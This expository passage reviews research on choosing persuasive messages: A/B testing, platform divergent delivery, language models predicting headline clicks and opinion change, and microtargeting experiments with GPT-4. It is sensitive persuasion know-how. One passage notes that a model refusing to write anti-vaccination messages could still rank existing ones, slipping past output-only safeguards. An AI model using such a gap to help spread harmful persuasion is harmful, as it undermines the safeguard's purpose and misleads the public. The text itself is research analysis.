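Early contact can look effective if the campaign measures the result immediately. In experiments more than two months before a general election, the average immediate effect was 2.1 points, though its interval just included zero. Later measurements averaged −0.6 points. A television campaign's effect fell from 5.4 points to −0.2, and a mail campaign's fell from 3.0 to −0.7.

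The ranking of variants can change over time only if some effects fade faster than others. Suppose advertisement A moves voters by three points at first and its effect halves every week, while B moves them by two points and its effect halves every four weeks. A will do better in a survey on the first day, but B overtakes it on the sixth day, and after two weeks B's effect is 1.4 points and A's is 0.75.

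A campaign could guard against this by using a later survey to choose between variants, but by then the differences between them are smaller. If all the effects have fallen to a quarter of their original size, the survey needs 16 times as many people to choose with the same accuracy.

### When the platform chooses who sees each variant

Testing variants on a social media platform also mixes the effect of the message with the effect of the audience. Platforms such as Facebook randomly decide which users may see advertisement A and which may see B. Then an algorithm picks the people within each group who seem most likely to respond to their group's advertisement. The variants therefore reach different kinds of people, which is called *divergent delivery*.

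Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, tested recruitment advertisements for the City of Detroit on 96,150 users and found that different advertisements reached different mixes of people. Women made up 52.2 per cent of the people who saw advertisements for a domestic violence officer, but 47.4 per cent of those who saw advertisements for a patrol officer. This difference is small, but gender is one of the few characteristics that Facebook reports to advertisers. The algorithm also uses many that Facebook doesn't report, so advertisers can't correct for them.

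The better advertisement can even lose. Braun and Schwartz imagine an audience of "poets" and "quants" and two advertisements, one built on words and one on numbers. The effects are on an arbitrary scale:

| Advertisement | Effect on poets | Effect on quants | Share of viewers who are quants | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The Words advertisement works better on both groups, but Numbers wins the test because the algorithm shows it mostly to quants, who respond more than the other group to both advertisements. If quants had made up 57 per cent of the viewers of each, Words would have won by 23 to 20.

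In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured how common such imbalances are. Four of the five researchers work for Meta at least part-time. In 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms, 22 per cent of the differences between the variants' audiences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In tests that compared an advertisement with no advertisement, the figure was 0.16 per cent. The researchers found no imbalance when the variants had identical settings, including budget, targeting and placement, but only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest conditions.

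Burtch and colleagues defend divergent delivery as intentional. They argue that an advertiser who will run the winner on the same platform, with the same algorithm, wants to know how each advertisement performs with the audience it will get there. This is a good argument when the goal is blind selection. But the test result may not hold on television or in the post, and it is a poor basis for a theory about which messages persuade.

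Even if an advertiser stays on the platform, these tests count all purchases by people who saw the advertisement, including those who would have bought anyway. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an advertisement breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the algorithm shows one variant to people who are one percentage point more likely to buy anyway, that difference is 60 times as large as the break-even effect. The advertiser could then choose the variant that is best at reaching existing customers.

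The wording of a message can change who sees it. El Fraihi and colleagues found that when a language model wrote an advertisement for a demographic group, Meta's algorithm delivered it up to 8 per cent more to that group, without any instruction to do so.

### Where a persuader has enough feedback

A persuader who tests many variants gets plenty of feedback on clicks, viewing time and sign-ups, but very little on lasting changes in votes or beliefs. The gain in votes from choosing variants by their clicks, for example, depends on how strongly the variants' true effects on clicks and votes are correlated.

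If a huge online test ranked the ten presidential advertisements perfectly by clicks, and the correlation between true effects on clicks and on vote choice were 0.2, picking the most-clicked advertisement would gain 0.10 points. The survey test with 717 people per advertisement gains 0.27. The correlation would have to be above 0.52 for choosing by clicks to do better. If it were −0.2, the most-clicked advertisement would be 0.10 points worse than average in a test of ten and 0.22 points worse in a test of a thousand, so testing more variants would do more harm. Nobody has measured this correlation well, though Meta already uses clicks to train a model to write advertisements.

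A rich persuader can buy better feedback. Barnes's $100 million would pay for 30 million chats with a survey at the end. If opinions vary as much as in the earlier example, that is enough to compare about 760 ways of conducting the conversation, with a good chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference between any two. The surveys would show what changes people's answers straight after a chat, but the persuader would still have to check whether the change lasts.

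Past experiments can also show which easily collected measurements predict an outcome that is harder to measure. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses A/B tests at a large technology company to look for short-term measures whose changes track those in a long-term goal. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on Meta's experiments to predict an advertising campaign's real effect from its settings and results, including clicks. The model explained 88 per cent of the variation, compared with 19 per cent for last-click attribution.

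This takes a large archive of experiments that measured the real outcome. The model explained 37 per cent of the variation when it was trained on only 50 experiments. Its predictions were also considerably worse for years missing from the training data. Meta had 2,226 suitable experiments on purchases. Kalla and Broockman searched the literature and wrote to other researchers, but found only 40 on votes.

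## Whether people or language models can pick the winner without a test

A campaign that can't test its messages on real votes usually relies on someone's judgment, and some consultants charge a lot for theirs. To find out how good that judgment is, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues collected 172 short written messages for or against 21 policies, such as legalising marijuana (*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, 2024). The messages came from sources including advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. One message, quoted in Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), argues for legal marijuana by citing a Gallup poll in which 66 per cent of Americans supported it.

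The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people either to a group that read messages about three of the issues or to a control group that read none. They then asked everyone for their opinions to estimate each message's persuasive effect. They also collected about 86,000 predictions of these effects from 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople.

Practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance. Laypeople greatly overestimated the messages' effects, but after allowing for this overestimate, practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate. Long experience and expertise on the issue didn't help. According to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, 83 per cent of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than six years and 91 per cent had helped to develop messages.

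If "barely better than chance" means picking the better of two messages 53 per cent of the time, the selection accuracy, r, is 0.09. Choosing among the ten presidential advertisements in the earlier example with that accuracy would gain 0.05 points over the average advertisement, compared with 0.27 for the test with 717 people per advertisement.

The practitioners may be somewhat better than this, because the survey was noisy too. Each message had at most about 390 readers. If messages about policies differ as much as the 2020 downballot advertisements did, and answers vary by the same 15 points, even a perfect judge would agree with the survey on only about two-thirds of pairs. Under those assumptions, a judge whose predictions correlated with the survey's results at r = 0.09 would have a correlation of about 0.18 with the true effects.

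The study also tested a narrow kind of judgment. Practitioners read a message of a couple of sentences and guessed how the general public would react. Unlike the employee who wrote the flu letter, they couldn't telephone anyone. Organisations had already chosen these messages for use, so the worst ideas were probably missing. Most of the practitioners (72 per cent) were Democrats.

Averaging the predictions of many poor judges can produce a good prediction. If each judge has an r of 0.09 and their mistakes are unrelated, the average of 100 judges' predictions has an r of 0.67. Real practitioners surely share many mistaken ideas about persuasion, so their average would be less accurate than that, though it could still be useful even if no single practitioner's forecast is.

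*Politicizing mask-wearing* found more forecasting skill among experts. In it, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. The experts beat the laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the real effects, though every group overestimated them. Seven messages are too few to measure a correlation well, so this is weaker evidence than the results for the 172 political messages.

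### Language models and Upworthy's headlines in 2024

Ye and colleagues examined whether a language model could replace Upworthy's tests. They used 17,681 tests in which only the headline varied, averaging 4.37 headlines each, so random guessing would pick the winner about a quarter of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did no better than that. GPT-4 picked the winner 37.85 per cent of the time, and adding a few solved examples to the prompt raised this to 40 per cent at best.

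Models trained on past tests did better. Ye and colleagues turned each headline into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used linear regression to predict click-through rates. This method picked the winner 46.28 per cent of the time. They also *fine-tuned* Llama-3, an open language model from Meta with eight billion parameters, by continuing its training on headlines and their click-through rates. This model picked the winner 46.86 per cent of the time. They concluded that language models couldn't replace experiments, but that predictions could make experiments cheaper.

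The LOLA method gives the predictions to a bandit algorithm. The standard algorithm it builds on estimates each headline's click-through rate, with a margin for uncertainty, and shows the next reader the headline whose estimate plus margin is highest. A headline with few views has a wide margin, so it can be shown even if its estimate is low. As views accumulate, the margin shrinks and weak headlines drop out.

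The standard algorithm starts by treating all headlines as equally good, so it wastes readers on bad ones. LOLA treats each prediction as if it were data from earlier readers. If the model predicts a click rate of 1.5 per cent, the algorithm might begin with 1,000 imaginary views and 15 imaginary clicks. After 3,000 real views and 30 real clicks, its estimate is 45/4,000, or 1.13 per cent. As real views accumulate, they outweigh a wrong prediction. Ye and colleagues used past tests to decide how many imaginary views to give a prediction.

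In simulations on Upworthy's records with few readers available, both LOLA and the fine-tuned model on its own got 8 to 9 per cent more clicks than an ordinary test that then shows everyone the winner, and 6 to 7 per cent more than the standard bandit algorithm. With many readers, LOLA got 4 to 5 per cent more clicks than both the ordinary test and the model on its own, which did not learn from the readers. It also got 2 to 3 per cent more than the standard bandit algorithm.

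### The same model before and after training on clicks

Two years later, Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, before and after training it on clicks. They gave it 2,892 pairs, each made up of two Upworthy headlines for the same article. Before this training, when asked which headline it would click on, the model picked the winner 53.7 per cent of the time. Afterwards, it was right 86.5 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far larger and more capable model from Anthropic, reached 72.1 per cent without such training.

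The training presents all the headlines from one test as options A, B, C and so on, and asks which one readers clicked the most. The model's output is a probability for each letter. Training then adjusts a small set of added weights, leaving the original model unchanged, so that the probabilities move towards each headline's share of the click-through rates. In the test about New York's water, the rates were 0.56, 0.72 and 1.24 per cent, so the targets would be 22, 29 and 49 per cent. The remaining error is

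error = Σ q × ln(q/p)

where q is a headline's target share, p is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the headlines in the test. The error is zero if all the probabilities match. If the model gave each of the three headlines a third, the error would be 0.058. Because the shares always add up to one within a test, an article that everybody wants to read doesn't make all its headlines look good.

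Jung and An trained on headlines from before October 2014 and tested on later ones, which matches how a publisher would use such a model more closely than a random split does. They left out the months affected by the cache fault. They also checked whether the model had memorised the headlines that Upworthy published, which were all winners. When given the first half of each of 600 headlines, the original model completed only one exactly, and it was no better at reproducing winners than losers.

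Attempts to improve the untrained models achieved little. Opus 5.5 reached 73.7 per cent on a subset of 600 pairs when it reasoned at length and took a majority of five votes. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5.5 got 62.8 per cent when asked directly and 71.2 per cent when each question came with ten similar pairs and their winners. A simple classifier trained on past winners, using only the words and pairs of words in each headline, reached 69.4 per cent. After training on clicks, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters got 83.2 per cent, 11 points more than Opus 5.5.

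Jung and An had hoped to improve further with a method that fits the actual numbers of views and clicks instead of shares. It scored 87.4 per cent, but the improvement of 0.9 points had a 95 per cent interval from −0.2 to 2.0, so it did not meet the standard they had set in advance.

### What 86.5 per cent is worth

The 46.86 per cent that Ye and colleagues reported and the 86.5 per cent measure performance on different tasks. Ye and colleagues' models had to pick the best of about four headlines, and the runner-up is often nearly as good. The model that scored 86.5 per cent was choosing between two headlines. When it has to pick the best of about four, it is right 46.1 per cent of the time.

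The usual formula converts 86.5 per cent to an r of 0.91, compared with only 0.81 for an Upworthy test with 48 clicks per headline if τ is 20 per cent of the average click-through rate. Taken literally, this would make the model better than the tests it learned from, but the pairs were easy. Jung and An took the most clearly different pair from each test and skipped the third of tests in which no pair differed significantly. Among the pairs they kept, the small trained model's accuracy fell from 87.1 per cent on the third with the largest gaps in clicks to 79.8 per cent on the third with the smallest. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 77.5 to 67.3 per cent.

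The rate of finding the best headline is a fairer guide because it covers every test in the period. If scores and results follow bell curves and each test has four headlines, a rate of 46.1 per cent implies a correlation of about 0.50 between the scores and the measured click-through rates. Dividing by the test's own r of 0.81 gives a correlation of about 0.62 with the true rates. The assumed τ of 20 per cent also fits Jung and An's data. Two-thirds of the tests contained a significantly different pair of headlines, which is about what that τ would produce, whereas only about a fifth would if headlines made no difference.

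| How the publisher chooses | Right on clearly different pairs | r from the formula | Rough r for ordinary headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the 8B model | 53.7% | 0.12 | Below 0.1 |
| Classifier based on words | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.3 |
| Asking Opus 5.5 | 72.1% | 0.64 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| 8B model trained on clicks | 86.5% | 0.91 | 0.6 |
| A test with 48 clicks per headline | – | – | 0.8 |

The last column is approximate, especially for the two models that answered without training, because Jung and An measured them only on the easy pairs. On these figures, using the trained model to pick the best of four headlines gains about 13 per cent over the average, compared with 7 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 17 per cent for the test. The trained model is about as accurate as a test with 16 clicks per headline, which would take about 1,200 views of each.

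These figures help to explain LOLA's results. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the test's, adding the model to a test with 16 clicks per headline raises r from 0.62 to 0.75, but adding it to a test with 48 clicks per headline raises r only from 0.81 to 0.85. A good prediction therefore helps a publisher with few readers to spare for testing much more than it helps one that can run a proper test.

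### Asking a model to play the audience

In the real tests, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to those without (correlation −0.17), but the untrained 8B model picked them slightly more often than others (+0.08). Opus 5.5 got the direction right but underestimated the effect by more than half. Training the 8B model on clicks corrected its error almost completely.

Jung and An give an example with two headlines about Batman's mental health. The one that ended with a question got a click-through rate of 0.27 per cent, and the other got 1.20 per cent. Both the untrained 8B model and Opus 5.5 picked the one with the question. Jung and An suggest that untrained models reproduce what people say they prefer rather than what they click on, but they didn't survey readers, who might not say they prefer question headlines.

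Telling a model to act as a reader also seems to make its forecasts worse. Sonnet 5.5 was right on 68.0 per cent of pairs when asked which headline got more clicks and 65.5 per cent when asked which it would click on. The smaller Haiku 5.5's accuracy fell from 61.4 to 51.1 per cent. This matters because many companies now want to test messages on *simulated audiences*, in which a language model answers as each of many invented people.

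Simulated audiences have had mixed results. Jung and An's mixture of eight invented personalities, each with examples from past tests, got 71.0 per cent of the 600 pairs right, about the same as Opus 5.5 on its own. They also cite a study by Maiorano in which a panel of ten invented readers ranked Upworthy headlines less accurately than a prompt about one generic reader. Two other projects they cite simulated A/B tests with agents built from behavioural data, and matched the direction of past results 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

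A simulated audience can give realistic answers and still be a poor guide to which message will work best. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports tests in which language models predicted people's climate beliefs, support for climate policies and environmental behaviour. Models that matched people's real answers about equally well could differ greatly in how accurately they estimated the effects of the experimental treatments. Choosing the prompts that produced the most realistic answers made those estimates worse.

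One likely reason is that a person's politics usually affect their opinion far more than any message does. A model prompted with someone's party and age can therefore give realistic answers even if it ignores the message. But a campaign choosing between two messages needs the model to respond to them as people would.

A digital twin is a language model given detailed personal information about one individual so that it can imitate them. A common complaint about simulated audiences is that their members are too alike, and digital twins could in principle make them more varied. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* identifies five systematic distortions in such twins. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that simulated respondents are unreliable substitutes for people, and mainly explores a safer design that uses the model's predictions alongside human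 data.

### News clicks, watch time and likes

Training on past behaviour doesn't always beat asking a capable model. Jung and An repeated their comparison on MIND, a Microsoft dataset of news articles. The task was to pick which of up to five titles a particular reader had clicked, and guessing would be right about 22 per cent of the time. Without any information about the reader, the trained 8B model got 31.0 per cent right and Sonnet 5.5 got 28.7 per cent on the same 1,000 lists.

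Adding the last ten titles the reader had clicked raised both by about nine points. On 3,000 further lists, Sonnet 5.5 with the reader's history got 38.6 per cent right and the trained model got 38.1, so training on clicks had no clear advantage. For these articles, the reader's history helped more than training did. However, the titles led to different articles, and a reader who likes football may click on any football story, so this result doesn't show that different people need different headlines for the same article.

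To test predictions of watch time, Jung and An used pairs of short videos that a Chinese platform had inserted at random into people's feeds. The models had to predict from the captions alone which video a person watched for longer. The trained model was right only 56.2 per cent of the time, and Sonnet 5.5 was right 53.5 per cent of the time on a subset. Adding the viewer's history raised Sonnet's accuracy to 59.4 per cent but hardly helped the trained model, perhaps because it was never trained to use the history. Captions may also contain very little of what keeps people watching.

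The trained model did better at predicting likes. Using each video's title and written descriptions of four frames, it had to tell which of 200 new videos had many likes per view and which had few. It was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for Sonnet 5.5. But the platform chose whom to show each video to, so some of the pattern may reflect those choices rather than the videos' appeal.

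### Forecasting changes of opinion

Predicting persuasive effects is a different task from predicting clicks, and the largest study of it is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* by Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026). They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They then had GPT-4 simulate how Americans like these would respond to each version of the material, and estimated each effect by comparing the simulated answers across versions.

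GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, so GPT-4 wasn't simply reproducing results from that data. Pooled human forecasts were about as accurate, which is compatible with Broockman and colleagues' finding that individual practitioners predicted poorly.

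But a correlation across 70 experiments is weak evidence that a model can choose among variants. Suppose the average effects of experiments have a standard deviation of three points, and the effects of messages within each experiment have a standard deviation of one point. A model that predicted the experiment's average effect for every message in it would have a correlation of 0.95 with the actual effects, but would be no help in picking a message.

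Megastudies, like the one on flu vaccination, are closer to the problem a persuader faces. Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined 15 of them, with 606 effects. The correlations were lower, but still comparable to those for experts' pooled predictions.

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Halving all the predictions would correct this without changing which message ranks first, so the exaggeration matters more when a campaign is deciding whether any message is worth sending than when it is choosing among them. Bickley also notes that the average of the model's and people's forecasts was more accurate than either alone.

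The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model might refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but still help somebody choose the most effective ones from an existing set. Safeguards that only check what a model writes would miss this use.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models much newer than GPT-4 on economics experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The models read the researchers' plans and predicted the size of each effect in standard deviations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 predictions for 21 papers. After allowing for noise in the experiments, its average squared error was 0.0145, compared with 0.0323 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.0383 for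 always predicting zero.

GPT-5.1 had an error of 0.0245 on the same papers, so later models have improved considerably. But Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.0149, nearly as low as GPT-6 Astra's. The models also made larger errors where they had predicted a wider range, so a persuader could use their estimates of uncertainty to decide which messages still need a test. However, Vivalt's experiments covered many kinds of economic programmes and policies, and telling a large programme from a trivial one is probably easier than telling which of two letters about flu vaccination works better.

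Predicting the direction of an effect is easier than estimating its size. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated group discussions of foreign policy decisions with real ones. The treatments moved both kinds of group in the same direction in five of six comparisons. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because random guessing would match at least five of six about 11 per cent of the time. A model that predicts only direction also can't pick the best of ten letters about flu vaccination if all ten would have a positive effect.

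### A model of the audience built by selection

The trained 8B model is a reward model that can stand in for a model of the audience, although its training included no description of readers. Training kept whatever adjustments brought its predictions closer to past clicks, so the model is itself a product of blind selection. The results of thousands of tests that Upworthy ran, each to choose one headline, now also help to choose new headlines.

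Jung and An trained a simple classifier on the original 8B model's internal activity, without changing the model, and the classifier picked the winner in 81.3 per cent of pairs. Asking the same model to pick gave the right answer in 53.7 per cent. The model had apparently learned most of the relevant information from ordinary text, and the click records were needed mainly to learn which parts of that information predict clicks. A persuader with a good language model may therefore need less feedback than one who has to learn about the audience from scratch.

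The method still needs a lot of feedback. Jung and An's full training set had 7,537 groups of headlines. With half of them, accuracy on the clear pairs fell from 86.5 to 84.5 per cent, and with a quarter it fell to 77.8, only about six points above Opus 5.5. Swayable's archive has only 146 experiments. A political campaign that used this method with so few tests might do no better than if it asked a capable model, and the next election's voters might also respond differently.

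What worked in headlines was fairly stable over time. Jung and An trained one version of their model only on tests from before late June 2013 and tested it on headlines from 2015. Its accuracy was 4.1 points lower than after full training. A similar experiment with a simpler classifier suggests that much of this kind of loss comes from having fewer training examples. But Hewitt and colleagues' rules for political advertisements often failed within two years. A new election changes the candidates and the issues, while Upworthy was still attracting a similar audience with similar stories.

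The trained model can rank a question headline below a plain one without representing why readers avoid questions. Learned associations like this are enough to rank new headlines that resemble old ones. They would not help with the flu letter about evening hours if no past letter had mentioned opening times, though a language model might still predict from general knowledge that the hours matter.

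## Experiments that fit the message to the person

Few experiments compare messages fitted to the recipient with the best single message found by testing. Most compare the fitted message with one meant for somebody else or with an untested one, and both are easier to beat.

### Targeting against the winner of a test

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). *Microtargeting* is targeting that uses detailed personal data. They chose two policies: an immigration bill called the US Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everybody. More than 23,000 people first watched one of many video advertisements for a policy or, in the control group, received only basic information about it, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the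 way people think*. The researchers used the results to identify the best advertisement overall and to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on people with particular characteristics.

The researchers then ran a new experiment with more than 5,000 people. Some saw the advertisement that had done best overall, some saw one picked at random, and some saw one chosen for them using the model. The targeted advertisements changed support for the policies by about 70 per cent more than the best overall advertisement did.

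The model used one to four characteristics, such as party, ideology, age and moral values. One characteristic worked as well as several, so a campaign that knew only each voter's party might have got the full benefit. "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," says David Rand, one of the researchers, meaning that simple targeting was enough.

The gain came mostly from one of the two policies, and it was smaller in a further experiment where the model chose which policy to discuss with each person. The 70 per cent figure is also rough. If the 5,000 people were split evenly between the policies and groups, and their answers had the usual standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, as large as the average effect of a presidential advertisement in 2020.

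A gain of 70 per cent is far more than the theory predicts for candidate advertisements. With the ten presidential advertisements, even perfect targeting would gain that much only if the personal part of an advertisement's effect varied more than two and a half times as much as its overall quality. Policy advertisements may differ more in whom they suit, because an argument about border security and one about keeping families together could appeal to supporters of opposite parties.

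This kind of targeting is also a form of blind selection, because the model learned from people's responses which advertisement suited which group, without a theory of why. Harukawa (2021) contrasts two ways of matching people to advertisements. The first is to deduce the match from a theory about personality types. The second, which Harukawa uses, is to train a model directly on which candidate people prefer. The direct approach needs a lot of feedback, and Rand points out that this is harder for campaigns to get than for companies that sell products.

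### Messages that GPT-4 wrote for one reader

Personal information is of limited use to a persuader who can only choose among existing advertisements, but a language model can write a new message for every reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 people's self-reported age, education, party and other characteristics, and had it write a message of about 200 words for each person on the spot. Other people got a message GPT-4 had written for somebody with different characteristics, or one written without any personal information. A control group got no persuasive message.

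Hackenburg and Margetts report that the experiment had 8,587 participants. The table shows the persuasive effects in percentage points. Issues with more precise results count for more in the last row.

| Issue | Written for the reader | Written for someone different | No personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
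| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| All four | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

The personalised messages did significantly worse than the impersonal ones on NATO and China. Across all four issues they did 1.37 points worse, which could be due to chance (P = 0.226). These figures imply a 95 per cent interval from 3.6 points worse to about 0.9 points better. Even at the favourable end of that interval, personal information would have made the messages only 14 per cent more effective.

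In the NATO results, the apparent benefit of personalisation also depends on the comparison. The personalised message was almost six times as effective as one written for somebody else, and a researcher who had tested only those two would have concluded that personalisation worked very well. But the personalised message was a third less effective than the one GPT-4 wrote without knowing anything about the reader. That generic message had not been selected by testing, so the personalised messages failed to beat an easier benchmark than the one Tappin and colleagues used.

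Giving GPT-4 more information about readers hardly changed how persuasive its messages were. Each additional characteristic raised the effect by an estimated 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and messages based on one characteristic did about as well as those based on nine. Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The strongest argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may be inaccurate about what particular groups believe. Or it may be accurate about a group's average opinion but treat every member as a stereotype, which could put people off. A better model could correct the last two problems but not the first.

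*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reported a similar result from two experiments, one on immigration. Most of the AI messages shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, but customised messages did not clearly do better than one generic message.

### Personality instead of demographics

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that the GPT-4 experiment was bound to find no effect. They argued that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough, and that the researchers should have given it "rich psychological characteristics" such as personality instead of "simple sociodemographics".

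*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested advertisements matched to personality. The researchers asked a language model to write one iPhone advertisement for somebody "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for somebody "reserved and quiet". Participants said which they found more effective, then took a personality test. In the larger of two such studies, with 471 people, somebody one standard deviation more extraverted than average favoured the extraverted advertisement by an extra 0.29 standard deviations. Openness and conscientiousness had smaller effects, and agreeableness had none.

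The researchers then asked people how much they would pay. When participants saw several iPhone advertisements, those who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion would pay $33 more for the phone in the advertisement written for extraverts. But people who see several versions may notice how they differ. A stricter study showed each of 320 people only one iPhone advertisement and one political speech. Matching still raised people's ratings of the messages, but it did not significantly change how much they would pay or donate.

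All these comparisons were between matched and mismatched messages, or between people whom one message fitted more or less well. The last study in the article added generic advertisements. ChatGPT wrote an advertisement for each of 297 people based on their most extreme trait, and the researchers compared these with five advertisements it had written from prompts such as "Write a short ad for a Nike Sneaker". Matz and colleagues conclude from their studies together that personalised messages have more influence than non-personalised ones. But a persuader who had tested fifty generic advertisements would have had a better one to compare with the personalised advertisements.

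The researchers used a single trait because, in early trials, ChatGPT handled a full personality profile badly, adding one trait to another instead of combining them. Teeny and Matz recommend richer information, but the extra information did not help in these trials either.

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accept the first objection. Their data contained only slight evidence of personalisation, since readers of the tailored messages were 4.3 points more likely to say that the message would persuade somebody "somewhat similar" to themselves. They call the second objection puzzling, because party, race, age and gender strongly influence political attitudes, and campaigns have this information about voters but seldom know their personalities. They also point out that they measured changes in opinion, unlike several of the studies that Teeny and Matz cited. They had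 described their result as a lower bound on what language models can do, and had never said that personalisation couldn't work.

The exchange narrowed the disagreement to which personal information is useful. Settling that would require comparing personality-based messages with a strong generic one by measuring people's opinions, and nobody in the exchange had done so.

### The Facebook trials and their critics

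The best-known evidence for personality targeting comes from three advertising campaigns on Facebook. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* describes how Matz and colleagues (2017) predicted users' personalities and showed them advertisements to match, in trials that reached more than 3.5 million people. Matching advertisements got up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or standard ones.

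These are large relative gains on very small numbers. The campaign with the 50 per cent figure advertised beauty products to about 3.1 million people, of whom 390 bought something. Showing people a matching advertisement instead of a mismatched one produced roughly one extra purchase per 20,000 people.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the trials were open to divergent delivery, because Facebook's algorithm chose who within each audience saw the advertisement. The people who saw a matching advertisement may therefore have been more likely to buy than those who saw a mismatched one. When so few people buy, slight differences between audiences can produce a gap of this size.

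Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results, and the pattern of the results gives them some support. In two of the trials, each of two advertisements was meant to do better with its own audience, for example one with extraverts and the other with introverts. If the algorithm had merely found better customers for one advertisement, that advertisement should have done better with both audiences. To produce a crossover, the algorithm would have had to find better customers mainly where the advertisement matched the audience. This is possible, because the algorithm chooses separately for each combination of advertisement and audience, and learning who responds to what improves its performance.

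The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) still recommends platform tests for predicting what will work on the same platform, so the Facebook trials may have been useful to the beauty retailer. The trials are much weaker evidence that people buy more because an advertisement fits their personality.

### Six facts about a debating opponent

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive in live debates. Each of the 900 participants debated either another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes on a question such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some of the opponents, both human and AI, received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants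 rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

GPT-4 with the six facts had 81 per cent higher odds of increasing its opponent's agreement than a human debater without them (95 per cent interval 26 to 161). Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22 per cent higher than the human's, a difference that could be due to chance. Human debaters did no better when they had the facts.

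The 81 per cent combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of telling it about the opponent. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal information isolates the second effect. Its odds were about 49 per cent higher with the information (P = 0.04), which implies an interval from roughly 2 to 117 per cent. With only 150 people on each side, the result is compatible with a large benefit or almost none. The experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts was big enough to rule out a large benefit, at least for its own messages.

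The debate format may have favoured personalisation. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences in each stage. A 200-word message can contain several arguments, so most readers will probably find one that appeals to them, but a debater with two sentences has to choose. Knowing that the opponent is a retired teacher or an unemployed graduate could help it choose a relevant argument. The researchers found no visible difference in style between GPT-4's personalised arguments and its other ones, so if the personal facts helped, they probably affected which argument it chose.

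The benefit was also less certain on topics where people had strong opinions. On those topics, GPT-4 with personal facts had 64 per cent higher odds of persuading people than a human debater, but the interval ran from 15 per cent lower to 216 per cent higher.

### Ratings, opinions and purchases

Besides the strength of the alternative message, the choice of outcome explains many of the contradictory results. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), matched political advertisements to people's personalities in four studies and asked them to rate how persuasive each one was on a five-point scale. It calculates that matching would "persuade" another 2,490 people out of every 100,000, but this means only that their rating of the advertisement would rise above the middle of the scale. People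 can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing how they vote.

Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, looked at the same data and found that the differences in effect between advertisements were far larger than the gain from personalisation. In the gain formula, τ was much larger than the part of the effect that depended on the person. A campaign with these advertisements would gain more by finding the best one than by matching each to a personality.

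The review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reports that people rated tailored messages as more persuasive, but none of the three studies that measured people's attitudes found a significant advantage over untargeted messages. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) adds that matching a model's rhetoric to the reader's party did not consistently help either.

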